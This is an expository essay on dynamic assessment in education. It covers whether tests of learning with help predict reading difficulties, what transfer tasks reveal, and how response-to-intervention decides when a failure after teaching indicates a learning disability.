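Elliott and colleagues ask for higher sensitivity without lower specificity, since any test can find more struggling readers by flagging more children. Krenca and colleagues came close with bilingual children in Canada. A dynamic word-learning game raised sensitivity by about 15 points, to 54%, and lowered specificity by about two, to 93%. The study had fewer than 100 children, however, so the improvement amounts to a few more children correctly flagged.

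Small samples are a general weakness of these studies. Dixon and colleagues cite a recommendation that such studies include about 200 children, on the assumption that one in ten has the disorder, and ten of the 15 studies had fewer. In a study of 100 children, ten of whom have the disorder, classifying one of those ten differently changes the sensitivity by ten percentage points.

### Beginners, older pupils and bilingual children

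Dynamic tests seem to add most when children have only just started to learn a skill. Before reading lessons begin, many children know hardly any letters, so most of them score near zero on a static test, which cannot tell them apart (a floor effect). A dynamic test can avoid this because the examiner teaches every child a few invented letters and sees who learns to read with them. Gellert and Elbro gave Danish children such a test before and after formal reading lessons had started. The earlier test added 3–5% to the prediction of who would have reading difficulties in second grade, and the later one added 1–3%.

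The advantage may also be temporary. In another study of 160 Danish children, Gellert and Elbro tested awareness of speech sounds in kindergarten. The dynamic score added 7% to the prediction of word reading at the end of that year and 3% the following November, but nothing significant by the end of first grade, 17 months after the test. Wood and colleagues similarly found weaker correlations at ages eight and nine than at younger ages. If floor effects explain this, a dynamic test mainly lets a school learn early what static tests will show later. That would still be valuable, because early help with reading tends to work better.

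A test of learning can still improve predictions years later. Poulsen and Elbro taught 137 Danish children the made-up names of three cartoon animals before reading lessons began. How well the children learned the names added 6% to the prediction of how well they read invented words in fifth grade, even after the researchers allowed for first-grade decoding. Few studies have followed children for that long, and most studies of speech sounds and decoding stop by the end of first grade.

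How closely the dynamic task resembles the outcome also matters. Learning to decode invented words predicts reading disorder well, whereas in one of Swanson's studies of working memory, dynamic scores correctly classified at most 15.4% of the children with a reading disorder. In *A comparison of dynamic assessment and progress monitoring* (2006), Caffrey compared a dynamic test with brief weekly reading checks in 25 kindergartners and 95 first graders. Among the first graders, the dynamic test made the largest unique contribution to predicting how accurately they read real and invented words, while the weekly checks contributed most to predicting reading fluency.

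This pattern fits the modest claim that children who learn a little decoding easily tend to learn more of it easily. It fits less well with the idea that learning potential is a general quality of a child, because a task unlike reading should then also predict who will learn to read.

Advocates have long hoped that dynamic tests would be fairer to children who know little of the school's language. The best evidence comes from Petersen and colleagues, who studied 600 American children, including 300 Hispanic pupils, most of whom were still learning English. At the start of kindergarten, an examiner taught each child to read four nonsense words. The result added 7% to the prediction of reading disorder in second grade and 2% in fifth grade for White pupils, compared with 5% and 14% for Hispanic pupils.

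Wood and colleagues found that dynamic tests were about as closely related to word reading in bilingual as in monolingual children. This need not conflict with the finding above, because a dynamic test can predict equally well in both groups and still add more in one if the static tests predict less well there. Petersen and colleagues found roughly this pattern, since their static tests identified fewer of the struggling Hispanic readers. However, both comparisons between such groups that Dixon and colleagues found come from this one set of children, and Wood and colleagues found few studies of bilingual children.

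### If nothing changes at school

Elliott and colleagues object that these studies may judge dynamic assessment by the wrong standard. They imagine a girl called Olivia, who is struggling at school and scores low on standardized tests. A dynamic assessment indicates that she has a lot of untapped potential. Unless her circumstances change meaningfully, she will probably go on struggling, and the prediction will fail even though the assessment was correct. They conclude that predictive validity depends on the educational environment as well as the test.

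Good teaching can also make a sound prediction look wrong. If a test shows that a boy is likely to fail at reading and his school tutors him effectively, he may learn to read. Elliott and colleagues quote the psychologist Carl Haywood, who saw little satisfaction in predicting failure and wanted tests that help teachers prevent it.

The objection is reasonable, but people can use it to defend a test against any evidence. If Olivia improves, the assessment was right, and if she doesn't, her schooling was to blame. Vygotsky's own condition was nearly the opposite. He predicted that children will later do alone what they now do with help, provided their circumstances stay the same. Someone who accepted both excuses could explain a failure whether or not the child's circumstances had changed. The claim that Olivia has untapped potential is unfalsifiable unless the examiner also specifies what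 teaching would bring it out, and by when.

The argument also explains only some prediction errors. It can explain why a child with a good dynamic score does badly in an unchanged school, but not why a child with a poor score does well there, since that child succeeded without any transformation of their schooling. It doesn't fit easily with the findings of Petersen and colleagues either. Their dynamic test added more and more to the prediction for Hispanic pupils, though the study included no special programme. Perhaps several years of school in English were the change these children needed, but that is a guess.

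### How to test the objection

The objection does imply something that researchers can check. Better teaching should help children like Olivia more than it helps children with equally low static scores who gained little from the dynamic test. To find out, researchers would give both kinds of test to a large group of low-scoring children and then randomly assign them to ordinary teaching or to a specified better programme. The examiners would keep the dynamic results from the teachers, so that expectations could not affect the lessons. If Elliott and colleagues are right, average reading scores a year later might look like these invented ones:

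| Response to help in the dynamic test | Ordinary teaching | Better teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain | 52 | 70 |
| Small gain | 50 | 56 |

Under ordinary teaching, the two groups end up only two points apart, so the dynamic test would seem almost worthless. Under better teaching they end up 14 points apart, so the test did detect a difference that did not show up under ordinary teaching. If the gap were still two points under better teaching, the claim about hidden potential would have failed a fair test. If the gap were 14 points under both kinds of teaching, the dynamic test would be a useful predictor, but the objection would be unnecessary.

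Random assignment is essential because schools and parents don't give out good teaching at random. If promising children get more attention, their later success could come from the attention. The study would also have to be large, because comparing one gap with another takes about four times as many children as comparing two groups when the effect is the same size. The researchers would have to choose the better programme in advance too, or advocates could explain away a disappointing result by saying it was the wrong kind of teaching.

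In *Examining the Predictive Validity of a Dynamic Assessment of Decoding* (2014), Cho, Compton and colleagues followed 134 first graders who had made too little progress during six weeks of ordinary lessons. All of them then received 14 weeks of small-group tutoring, with weekly reading checks. Dixon and colleagues include this study among those in which dynamic decoding scores explained variance that static tests did not. Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs likewise concluded that dynamic tests can help identify children who will respond to instruction. This is encouraging, because hidden potential should emerge when children are given such help. But because every child in Cho and Compton's study was tutored, it can't show whether the dynamic test predicted progress better under tutoring than it would have under ordinary teaching.

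### Is the extra prediction worth the time?

Most of the dynamic reading tests that Dixon and colleagues reviewed took 15 to 20 minutes, though some took up to an hour. For a seven-year-old who already reads a little, that is a lot of an examiner's time for a small gain in accuracy. Dynamic tests are easier to justify for a five-year-old who cannot yet read or a child who has just begun to learn the school's language, especially if the test takes five minutes, like the one with four nonsense words.

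Elliott and colleagues want dynamic assessment to improve teaching more than they want it to improve prediction. In 2003, Elliott called for studies of whether its results lead to recommendations that teachers use and that help children progress more than they otherwise would have. Fifteen years later, he and his colleagues reported that nobody had published such a study. Frey and Niileksela wrote in October 2026 that research on dynamic assessment had become less common, particularly for general cognitive abilities. They think it is still unclear whether knowing how much support a pupil needs improves predictions of grades or graduation, or helps teachers choose a suitable method for that pupil.

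## Can a transfer task show whether help revealed an ability or built one?

A dynamic test can predict school marks well without showing what the help did. A transfer task, a new task that needs the same principle as the practised one, tests this more directly. If Ana has only memorized that 25 follows 1, 4, 9, 16, that won't help her continue 2, 6, 12, 20.

The psychologist Michelle Perry (1991) describes a range of such tasks, from near to far transfer. Near transfer is success on similar tasks that need the same rules, and far transfer is success on dissimilar tasks that need similar rules. For Ana, the sequence 2, 6, 12, 20 is a near item, because she can again write down the gaps (4, 6 and 8) and see that the next one is 10. A far item might be the letters B, C, E, H, L, where she has to think of counting the steps from each letter to the next (1, 2, 3 and 4), which leads to Q.

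The distance between two tasks depends on more than how similar they look. Preschoolers can carry a solution over from a story to a practical problem if the relations between the parts correspond, even when the tools look quite different. A similar-looking tool alone is not enough. Distance also depends on the child, so the letter series is a near item for someone who has played with codes and thinks of L as number 12.

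### Teaching a rule, then moving away from it

Campione and Brown used their ladders of hints for both practice and transfer items. In *Children's Learning and Transfer of Inductive Reasoning Rules*, Ferrara, Brown and Campione (1986) taught third and fifth graders to continue series of letters. For example, C R D S E T F U alternates between two alphabetical sequences, C D E F and R S T U, so the next two letters are G and V. In other series, one of the alternating letters stayed the same. Children got hints whenever they were stuck, until they could solve such problems alone.

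The near items used the same relations in new combinations. The far items added something nobody had taught, such as a sequence running backwards through the alphabet. In the furthest items, the task was presented as a secret code, so the child had to look for relations between two strings of letters rather than within one. For every item, the examiner again gave hints as needed and counted them.

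Counting hints on the new items gives more information than marking them right or wrong. Suppose two children each fail all five far-transfer items when working alone. With help, one needs a single vague hint per item, and the other needs five, including some that nearly give the answer. A static transfer test would give both children zero, while their hint counts would be 5 and 25.

Children with higher IQs generally needed fewer hints, and the gap between the IQ groups grew as the items became less like those taught. But Brown and Ferrara (1985), in *Diagnosing Zones of Proximal Development*, reported that for almost half of the children, IQ failed to predict how fast they learned, how widely they transferred what they had learned, or both. Some learned slowly but then did well on unfamiliar items, and some did the reverse.

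An earlier experiment by Campione, Brown and colleagues, *Breakdown in Flexible Use of Information* (1985), separates learning from transfer more clearly. Pupils with mild intellectual disabilities and other pupils of similar mental age learned rules for completing patterns of figures. The two groups learned about equally efficiently, but the pupils with disabilities needed more help on the transfer items, especially when a problem required them to combine rules they had learned separately. A tester who stopped at the end of the lesson would have concluded that both groups had acquired the same thing.

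Nancy Bryant extended the method to preschoolers in the early 1980s, using simple pattern problems in which the child works out a missing figure. The number of hints children needed on transfer problems helped predict how much they improved from the unaided pretest to the unaided posttest, beyond what their general ability predicted.

*Learning Mathematics in the Zone of Proximal Development* (Ferrara, 1987) gives the most useful figures. Kindergartners first tried single-digit addition word problems alone, with toys as props. Ferrara also measured their IQ and what they already knew about counting. An examiner then taught them to add by counting tokens, with hints as needed, and gave them transfer problems that differed systematically from the taught ones. Finally, the children tried addition problems alone again.

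IQ and knowledge of counting together explained up to 37% of the variance in residual gains (how much better a child did than the first test predicted). Transfer efficiency (how few hints a child needed on the transfer problems) explained another 32%. Dynamic tests typically add far less, about 5%, to predictions of later reading.

However, the two figures concern different outcomes. Ferrara was predicting improvement on the same kind of problem the children had just been taught, not their progress over years of school. The transfer problems also came before the final test and included hints, so they were part of the teaching. A child who needed few hints on them had perhaps already mastered the counting strategy. If so, the transfer score partly measured the gain it was supposed to predict.

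Ferrara concludes that the ability to apply prior knowledge flexibly matters in addition to intelligence and prior knowledge. This makes it hard to strictly separate revealing an ability from building one. A preliminary study had found three parts to preschoolers' knowledge of counting: the sequence of number words, the procedure of tagging objects one by one, and an understanding of when and why to count. A child might have the first two but not realize that a story about toys calls for counting. One sentence from the examiner may be enough for this child to add. The examiner has then revealed that the child can count and has used that skill to build a new ability to add.

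### What success on a new item rules out

A pupil who solves new items has done more than copy an answer, provided the new items differ enough from the old ones. If Ana learned the routine "add the next odd number" from 1, 4, 9, 16, she can continue the series 25, 36, 49 without understanding why the routine works. The routine fails on 2, 6, 12, 20 because the gaps between those numbers are even.

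Success says much less about whether she had the ability before the lesson. Suppose that examiners could somehow know the truth about many pupils, and found that 90% of those who already had the method solved the new items after a lesson. Among those who learned it during the lesson, 80% solved them, and among those who had only memorized answers, 10% did. If the three explanations were equally likely for Ana to begin with, the probabilities would change as follows:

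| Explanation of Ana's gain | Before the transfer task | If she succeeds | If she fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| She already had the method | 33% | 50% | 8% |
| She learned it in the lesson | 33% | 44% | 17% |
| She memorized answers | 33% | 6% | 75% |

The figures are invented, but any realistic ones would show the same pattern. Success on the transfer task nearly rules out memorizing, but it barely helps distinguish whether the help revealed an ability or built one, because a method learned a minute ago can also work on new problems. The same limit applies to transfer tests on trained language models.

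Harder transfer items may not show whether an ability is old or new. People sometimes apply old abilities more widely than new ones, but how widely they apply a new skill also depends on how they learned it. Perry notes that psychologists have generally expected learners to benefit more from teaching that explains a concept than from teaching that gives a procedure. If they are right, a pupil who has just understood why the gaps matter could do better on harder items than one who has used a memorized routine for years.

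### Abilities that do not transfer

A failure on a far item is hard to interpret too, since people often don't use what they know. *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) describes the best-known demonstration. A doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but rays that are strong enough would destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of students think of it unprompted. Other students first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads to arrive at the same time. About 30% of these students then solve the medical problem. When the experimenter suggests that the story might help, about 75% do.

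The suggestion contains nothing about rays or tumours, so it reveals what many of the students could already do with the story they had read. A tester who gave them the medical problem without the suggestion would have badly underestimated them. But the experimenter had supplied the story a few minutes earlier. The experiment therefore built the knowledge that the suggestion later revealed, and a single transfer score would not distinguish the two effects.

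### What else a tester needs

The first addition is a group that takes all the tests, including the transfer items, but gets no help. Children can learn from the tests themselves. Untrained children who take a conservation test, such as Galperin and Obukhova's bottles of water, three times may improve a good deal between the second and the third. Resing and Elliott used such a control group in *Dynamic testing with tangible electronics* (2011), where children completed series with physical pieces while sensors recorded their moves. Those trained with graduated prompts did significantly better than the controls on several series tasks, so repeated testing cannot explain all of the improvement.

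Resing and Elliott also used the records to see how children worked. As they had predicted, dynamic testing made children more analytical and reduced trial and error, though a sizeable minority used rather idiosyncratic methods. In *Progression and individual differences in children's series completion after dynamic testing*, Touw, Vogelaar and colleagues planned a similar comparison on a computer and examined whether trained children gave more advanced explanations as well as more correct answers. Such evidence helps to show that a child's method has changed, but not that the method is new to the child, who may have already known it and preferred to guess.

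To tell whether help revealed an ability or built one, the tester has to look at the content of the help. Imagine that 150 pupils average 4 out of 10 on number series, and an experimenter randomly assigns them to three groups of 50. The first group just takes a second test. The second hears a careful explanation of what they have to find, with encouragement to take their time, but nothing about patterns. The third gets the same explanation and encouragement, plus Ana's lesson about gaps. On new series, the groups average 5, 8 and 9.

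One mark of the third group's improvement would have come from taking the test again. The explanation and encouragement account for three more, and since they contained no method, pupils must have supplied it themselves. The lesson added only one mark. If the averages had been 5, 5 and 9, the lesson would have added four marks and the clear instructions none. That would be much better evidence that the lesson built a skill, though not conclusive, because "write down the gaps" could have reminded some pupils of a method they knew but had not thought to use.

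These are averages, so with results of 5, 8 and 9, most pupils may only have needed clearer instructions while a few learned the method from scratch. To learn about Ana in particular, a tester can give her help in stages, starting with help that doesn't include the method, and see at which stage she improves. The tester might also give Ana the letter series before any teaching. If Ana solves it by counting steps, she already had the principle, even if she did badly with numbers.

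The speed of a pupil's improvement is useful evidence mainly when combined with what the help contained. A pupil whose errors stop after hearing "you have to say what comes next" has hardly had time or material to learn anything about gaps. But Vygotsky's account of arithmetic lessons suggests that a principle can also become clear in a moment, so a sudden improvement after a lesson about gaps could mean that the lesson either revealed an ability or built one.

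Improvement that goes well beyond the content of the help suggests that the help removed an obstacle, or that the learner had simply become used to tests. Suppose Ana's lesson covers only number series, but she improves just as much on verbal analogies and on finding the odd one out. It is hard to see how knowing about the gaps between numbers could have taught her those. More probably, the session made her less nervous or showed her that the examiner expected her to think rather than guess. An improvement confined to what the examiner taught fits better with the help having built an ability.

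Finally, the tester should withdraw the help and retest Ana alone a week later. If she can no longer do the series, she may have depended on the examiner, forgotten the method, or become discouraged again. Only in the last case did she have the ability throughout. Records of how children work are also useful here. Children who have learned to sort items into categories before memorizing them may still sort them a week later, even though they no longer remember more. Psychologists call this a utilization deficiency, meaning that the child uses a strategy but gets little or no benefit from it. A tester who looked only at recall would think the training had no lasting effect.

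Taken together, these additions allow a tester to interpret patterns that would be ambiguous in a single score:

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Ana solves only the series shown in the lesson | She remembers the answers | Whether she would learn the method from more teaching |
| She solves new number series but not letter series | She can use the method with numbers | Whether she knew it before, and whether a hint would extend it to letters |
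| She solves both, but pupils who only retook the tests improve as much | Practice was enough | Whether they worked the method out or already had it |
| She solves both after hearing only what the task is, and pupils who only retook the tests do not improve | The help revealed an ability | Whether she had used the method before or devised it on the spot |
| Clear instructions do not help her, but after the lesson on gaps she solves both | The lesson built the ability | Whether it reminded her of a forgotten method |
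| She solves both with the examiner beside her and neither alone a week later | Her success depended on the help | Whether she lacked the method or only the confidence |

The best evidence in this table that help revealed an ability comes from cases where the help included no method for solving the problem. Transfer items add little to that evidence, since Ana would only have shown the same thing again by solving new number series. They matter more after a lesson, when the tester needs to know whether she learned a principle or a routine.

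Even in the best case, a person may have devised the method on the spot, which limits what a transfer task can show. Someone who can work out a method within seconds of understanding a question clearly had some ability already. Whether to call it the ability to solve number series or the ability to learn to solve them depends on what the test is meant to measure.

### Learning that shows only when there is something to learn from

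All the transfer tests in the table rest on the assumption that pupils show what they learned by solving new problems with what is already in their heads. Bransford and Schwartz (1999), in *Rethinking Transfer*, call this sequestered problem solving, because it cuts people off from books, colleagues and feedback, like a sequestered jury. They think it makes people look less capable than they are. They propose asking how well earlier experience has prepared someone to learn something new, which they call preparation for future learning.

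In one example, fifth graders and college students had to draw up a plan to save bald eagles from extinction. Neither group knew much about eagles, and both produced poor plans. As a test of transfer, the task suggested that the college students' extra years of education had achieved nothing. But when the two groups listed the questions they would want to research, the fifth graders asked mostly about individual eagles, such as how big they are and what they eat, while the college students asked about the relation between eagles and their habitat. The college students were presumably much better prepared to learn what a good plan requires.

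Schwartz and Martin (2004) tested the idea more rigorously in *Inventing to Prepare for Future Learning*, with ninth graders who had been studying statistics. The target was the standardized score, which expresses how far a result lies above or below average in units of the typical spread, so that results on different scales can be compared. A jump 20 centimetres above average, with a typical spread of 10 centimetres, scores 2. A throw 6 metres above average, with a typical spread of 4 metres, scores 1.5, so the jump was more exceptional.

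Some of the students had to invent their own way of making such comparisons from raw data, and none found a correct one. The others learned a graphical procedure from the teacher and practised it. Later, everyone took a test with a difficult problem that required standardized scores in an unfamiliar setting. Half of each group also got a worked example of the calculation on an earlier page of the test and had to follow it on another problem.

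The study crossed two kinds of preparation with two kinds of test, making four groups. Among students who had tried to invent a method and then saw the worked example, about 60% solved the difficult problem, compared with only about a third in each of the other three groups.

Without the worked example, the two kinds of teaching would have looked equally effective, so an ordinary transfer test would have missed whatever students gained from trying to invent a method. The worked example did little for students who had been taught a procedure. Because the design includes all four combinations, it shows that success depended on both trying to invent a method and seeing the worked example.

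The inventors had tried to standardize scores and failed, so the worked example in the test taught them the calculation rather than revealing an ability they already had. It did reveal a readiness to learn the calculation, which the earlier activity had built. This is close to Vygotsky's claim about children who succeed after a demonstration, but the evidence is better because the experimenters created the difference in readiness instead of finding it in children who might have differed in other ways.

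The experiment doesn't fully show what that readiness consisted of. Students who had struggled with the data may have understood better what a solution had to achieve. They may also just have read the worked example with more interest because they had wanted an answer for days. Either would have prepared them to learn, but only the better understanding is knowledge of statistics.

The idea can also be abused, because anyone whose pupils fail a transfer test can reply that the pupils are prepared to learn and that the test gave them nothing to learn from. Schwartz and Martin avoided this by choosing the resource in advance and showing that it helped one group more than another. Without such a comparison, claiming that pupils are prepared to learn is no better than claiming that Olivia has untapped potential.

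### Why brain training counts against wide transfer

Most of the successful transfers so far have stayed within a subject, from letter series to letter series or from one statistics problem to another. Gick and Holyoak's students carried a solution from a military story to a medical problem, but only a minority did so without a hint. Feuerstein and others hoped for much broader transfer, since correcting a faulty mental process should help a child in every subject that uses it.

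Elliott and colleagues find that the evidence has gone against this hope. Much of it concerns executive functions, which include controlling impulses and attention, holding information in mind while using it (working memory), and switching between ways of thinking. Children who are better at these also tend to do better in reading, mathematics and science, but it is unclear whether one causes the other. If better executive functions don't cause better schoolwork, then even training that succeeded in improving them would not improve schoolwork.

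Training improves performance on laboratory tasks, at least for a while, as one would expect from daily practice with constant feedback on a narrow task. Elliott and colleagues doubt that the gains always reflect better underlying function, since children may only have become familiar with the task or found a strategy that works nowhere else. The gains do not seem to carry over to classrooms, especially when children with reading difficulties train their working memory. Addressing such problems in the classroom itself has not reliably produced academic gains either. These findings agree with the discouraging review of 50 studies of cognitively focused teaching.

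Working memory training might have prepared children to learn, even if they did poorly on outcome tests that contained nothing to learn from. This defense, which borrows from Bransford and Schwartz, might explain a poor result on a test given the day after training. It is less convincing over a school year, because children have lessons, books and a teacher every day. If a better working memory had prepared them to learn to read, some of them should have read better by the end of the year.

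If training so rarely transfers to distant tasks, Ana's failure on the letter series in the table is weak evidence that the lesson taught her nothing about number series. Success on the letter series would not justify telling her school that she will now do better in history, either. Elliott and colleagues conclude that schools should spend their limited time teaching academic subjects directly. They cite the psychologist Jack Fletcher, who found that matching teaching to a pupil's strengths and weaknesses is best supported by evidence when those are academic skills.

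## When does failure after teaching count as inability?

Some pupils will make little progress in reading however directly a school teaches it. The school then has to decide whether they have a learning disability or the teaching was at fault. Many American schools use response to intervention (RTI). They first give a struggling pupil sound teaching and extra help, and consider a disability only if progress remains poor. RTI works like a dynamic test that lasts for months, but its most important result is a failure to improve.

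### Poor teaching and disability can look alike

American schools used to identify learning disabilities by comparing pupils' IQs with what they had learned. *Evaluation of Response to Intervention Practices for Elementary School Reading* (Balu, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) reports that a school had to document a significant gap between the two and rule out poor eyesight, emotional disturbance, poverty and similar causes. But a child of average intelligence who has had bad reading lessons shows the same gap.

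In 1987 Marie Clay, the New Zealand psychologist who founded the tutoring programme Reading Recovery, argued that almost every study of the causes of reading disability had failed to take account of how the children had been taught. The effects of poor teaching can look like an inborn weakness, because they include gaps in knowledge, ineffective strategies and often some discouragement. Vellutino (2010), in *Learning to be Learning Disabled*, recalls a lecture in which Clay doubted that learning disability was a useful concept at all and was scathing about the comparison with IQ.

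IQ is also a poor guide to how well a beginner should read. Vellutino, Scanlon and colleagues (1996), in *Cognitive Profiles of Difficult-to-Remediate and Readily Remediated Poor Readers*, tested two groups of normal first-grade readers with average IQs of 107 and 123. On the same word list, the first group read 37 words on average and the second 39.

Vygotsky addressed a similar problem when he supported the rule that only pupils with both low marks and low relative achievement should move to special schools. He said that a fail mark shows what a child does not know of the syllabus, but not how much the child has learned at school. Some pupils who failed constantly had made average progress, and a few had made good progress. He thought these pupils needed different conditions in their own school rather than a transfer.

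This rule protects a child who started far behind and is catching up, but not a badly taught child, whose marks and progress will both be low. Somebody has to examine the teaching to protect that child.

### The steps and their decision rules

Fletcher and Vaughn (2009) describe RTI as a set of processes that schools carry out in many different ways, rather than a single model. Most versions have three levels of help, called tiers, and follow roughly these steps:

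1. Screening: All pupils take a short test of skills such as matching letters to sounds, often two or three times a year. The school chooses a score, called the cut point, below which a pupil qualifies for extra help.
2. Classroom teaching (Tier 1): Every pupil gets the ordinary reading lessons. If a large share of the class falls below the cut point, the school should suspect the lessons or the cut point before it suspects the pupils.
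3. Small-group help (Tier 2): Pupils below the cut point get additional teaching in small groups, and staff test them frequently to see whether it is working. Those who catch up go back to ordinary lessons alone.
4. Intensive help (Tier 3): Pupils who are very far behind, or who made too little progress in Tier 2, get smaller groups, more time or both. If they still make too little progress, the school considers whether they have a disability.

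The 134 first graders in *Examining the Predictive Validity of a Dynamic Assessment of Decoding* moved from Tier 1 to Tier 2 after six weeks of slow progress. Pupils can move in either direction. In the schools that Balu and colleagues studied, 59% of first graders were in Tier 1 in autumn 2011, 25% in Tier 2 and 16% in Tier 3. By winter, about half of those in Tier 2 had moved up or down, while 86% of those in Tier 1 and 65% of those in Tier 3 had stayed in the same tier.

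### What American law requires

A federal regulation on identifying learning disabilities bars states from requiring schools to find a gap between IQ and achievement (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). States must also permit a process based on the child's response to research-based help, but the regulation does not require schools to use one.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 300.309 Determining the existence of a specific learning disability* requires a school's team to find that the child is achieving too little for their age or grade even with appropriate instruction. The team must also find either that the child made too little progress with research-based help or that the child has a relevant pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Finally, it must rule out certain other factors as the main cause, including poor sight or hearing, intellectual disability, emotional disturbance, economic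 disadvantage and limited English.

Whichever route the team takes, it must consider data showing that qualified staff gave the child appropriate instruction in ordinary classes. It must also consider a record of repeated assessments during that instruction, which the school must have shared with the parents. The rule dates from 2006, and the version in force in August 2026 had not changed since 2017.

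The rule requires the team to "consider" the evidence, but it does not specify how good the teaching must have been, how many weeks it should have lasted or how little progress is too little. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, does set a minimum time. It requires a difficulty to have lasted at least six months despite appropriate help, as Dixon and colleagues note. In *Smart RTI* (2012), Fuchs, Fuchs and Compton report that since 2004 there had been much debate about whether and how to combine a child's response to teaching with a broader evaluation of strengths and weaknesses.

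### Using tutoring to find the hard-to-help readers

Vellutino and colleagues tried to answer Clay's objection by tutoring poor readers before deciding which of them had a disability. They began with 1,407 kindergartners from middle- and upper-middle-class districts around Albany, New York. Halfway through first grade, they selected 118 poor readers, about 9% of the children teachers had rated. Each had scored at or below the 15th percentile on reading real words or on sounding out invented ones, and had an IQ of at least 90 on either the verbal or the non-verbal scale. By the usual criteria, all 118 had a reading disability.

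The researchers randomly assigned 76 of these children to tutoring and left the other 42 with whatever help their schools provided. The tutored children had half an hour alone with a tutor every day for about 15 weeks, typically 70 to 80 sessions. The tutors were qualified teachers with 30 hours of extra training. They spent roughly half of each session reading with the child and the rest on words, letter sounds and writing, depending on what the child needed. They recorded every session, and a supervisor reviewed one in ten.

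After one semester, 51 of the 76 children (67%) scored above the 30th percentile, well within the average range. Only 12 were still at or below the 15th. Vellutino and colleagues calculate that the share of children who looked disabled had fallen from 9% to 1.5%, or to 3% if the cut-off is the 30th percentile.

These figures probably make the tutoring look more effective than it was. A low score on either of two reading tests qualified a child for the study, but the later figures come from the average of both. On that average, the children who went on to improve fastest were already at the 22nd percentile before the tutoring began. Regression to the mean would also have raised some scores. Still, 45% of the tutored children finished above the 45th percentile, compared with 19% of the 26 children whose schools taught them only in small groups. The schools had decided who got small groups,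 so this comparison isn't fully random, but it suggests that many children who would have stayed behind with small-group help caught up with a tutor.

The researchers then sorted the tutored children into four groups by how fast their reading had grown since kindergarten. By the end of second grade, the slowest group averaged the 14th percentile and the fastest the 64th, although their average IQs (101 and 106) had not differed significantly.

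Slow growth can have different causes, so Vellutino and colleagues also looked at other abilities. The slowest group did worse than the fastest on phonological tests, which involve handling and remembering the sounds of language, but the groups differed little on tests of vocabulary, grammar and visual skills. Some differences had appeared in kindergarten, before most of the children had begun to read, so failure at reading could not have caused them.

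This is better evidence of a lasting weakness than non-response alone, but it doesn't rule out poor preparation. The slower and faster halves of the tutored children differed significantly on only two kindergarten tests, naming letters and naming numbers. Parents often teach both at home. The two groups did not differ significantly on splitting words into sounds, which depends less on such teaching.

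### Who counts as a non-responder

The number of children who "failed" after tutoring depends heavily on the cut-off. These are the numbers who would count as non-responders at the end of first grade under three different rules:

| A child is a non-responder if they score no higher than | After daily tutoring (76 children) | After small-group help at school (26 children) |
|---|---|---|
| the 15th percentile | 12 (16%) | 7 (27%) |
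| the 30th percentile | 25 (33%) | 12 (46%) |
| the 45th percentile | 42 (55%) | 21 (81%) |

Raising the cut-off from the 15th percentile to the 30th doubles the number of tutored children who seem to have a disability, without any change in the children. Dixon and colleagues list arbitrary cut-offs among the standard criticisms of the procedure. If reading ability is a continuum, as Vellutino and colleagues think, there may be no natural place to put the cut-off. A school could reasonably choose one based on how many children it can afford to help, but whether a child counts as disabled would then depend partly on the school's budget.

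The date of the test also matters. The slowest group averaged the 20th percentile in June, just after the tutoring, and the 5th that autumn. With a cut-off at the 15th, a typical member of the group would have passed in June and failed in the autumn. The drop is probably exaggerated, because the researchers used the autumn scores to define the group. But two of the other three groups also fell by about 12 percentile points.

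A third choice is whether to judge children by their final level or by their progress. During the tutoring semester, the slowest group, the "non-responders", learned to read 17 more words on the test, while normal readers of average IQ gained 10. The non-responders still remained far behind. They also gained less than the normal readers at sounding out invented words (4.6 against 6.3), so the answer depends on which reading test is used. Under the rule that Vygotsky supported, their progress with real words would have been a reason to keep them in an ordinary school.

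### When extra help did not help

Vellutino and colleagues trained and supervised their own tutors. Balu and colleagues evaluated the procedure for the US Department of Education in 146 elementary schools that had adopted it on their own at least three years earlier. They used a method called regression discontinuity. If a school's cut point on the screening test is 40, pupils who score 39 usually get extra help and those who score 40 usually don't, but the two groups are otherwise almost the same. If their reading differs at the end of the year, the assignment to extra help is the likely reason.

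In first grade, pupils just below the cut point ended the year 0.17 standard deviations lower on a broad reading test than they would have without the assignment. That is about a tenth of a year's learning. The estimates for second and third grade were +0.10 and −0.01, neither statistically significant. Of the 119 schools in the first-grade analysis, 15 had significantly negative effects and four had significantly positive ones.

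Some news reports concluded that RTI doesn't work and may do harm. Fletcher (2015), in *Evaluation of RTI Practices for Elementary School Reading*, calls this a clear misinterpretation. He and the evaluators agree that the design measures the effect only on pupils close to the cut point, who were just slightly behind, and not on pupils far below it, for whom the most intensive help exists. The result can therefore help schools decide whether to extend help to more pupils, but not whether to offer it at all.

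Fletcher also objects that many of the schools were not really carrying out the procedure. The evaluators surveyed staff and did not observe lessons. According to those surveys, 45% of the schools gave intervention to some groups at every reading level, and about two-thirds gave at least some of it during the ordinary reading lesson, where it may have replaced other teaching. Groups for weaker readers were only one or two pupils smaller. Fletcher puts the extra teaching time at about six minutes, but this seems to leave out the 27 extra minutes a week of small-group teaching that weaker readers in some schools got during ordinary lessons. He also says that 59% of the treated pupils stayed in Tier 1, but in the evaluation that figure is for all first graders.

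Fletcher concludes that the design's assumptions failed because so many pupils in the comparison group also got help. The study was therefore comparing some help with slightly more, which would explain why it found little benefit. It would not explain harm, because a weaker contrast should bring the estimate closer to zero without making it negative. Replacing good classroom teaching with something worse could make the estimate negative. Balu and colleagues suggest that schools may have picked the wrong pupils, or that the extra lessons may not have matched pupils' needs or fitted with their classroom lessons. They did not test any of these explanations, and Fletcher says he finds the negative result surprising.

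If one of these first graders was still reading poorly in June, the poor progress would be very weak evidence of a disability, because assignment to extra help had left such pupils slightly worse off on average. Yet the school's records would show screening, extra help and too little progress, which is the pattern that should raise the question of a disability.

### When a failure is informative

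A child's failure after teaching is weaker evidence of inability when the teaching is worse. In an invented example, 20 of 100 poor readers have a lasting difficulty with the sounds of words, and the other 80 have only been badly taught. Excellent tutoring brings 72 of the 80 and 4 of the 20 up to standard. That leaves 24 children below standard, of whom 16, or two-thirds, have the lasting difficulty. Mediocre tutoring brings up only 32 of the 80 and 2 of the 20. That leaves 66 children below standard, of whom only 18, or 27%, have the difficulty.

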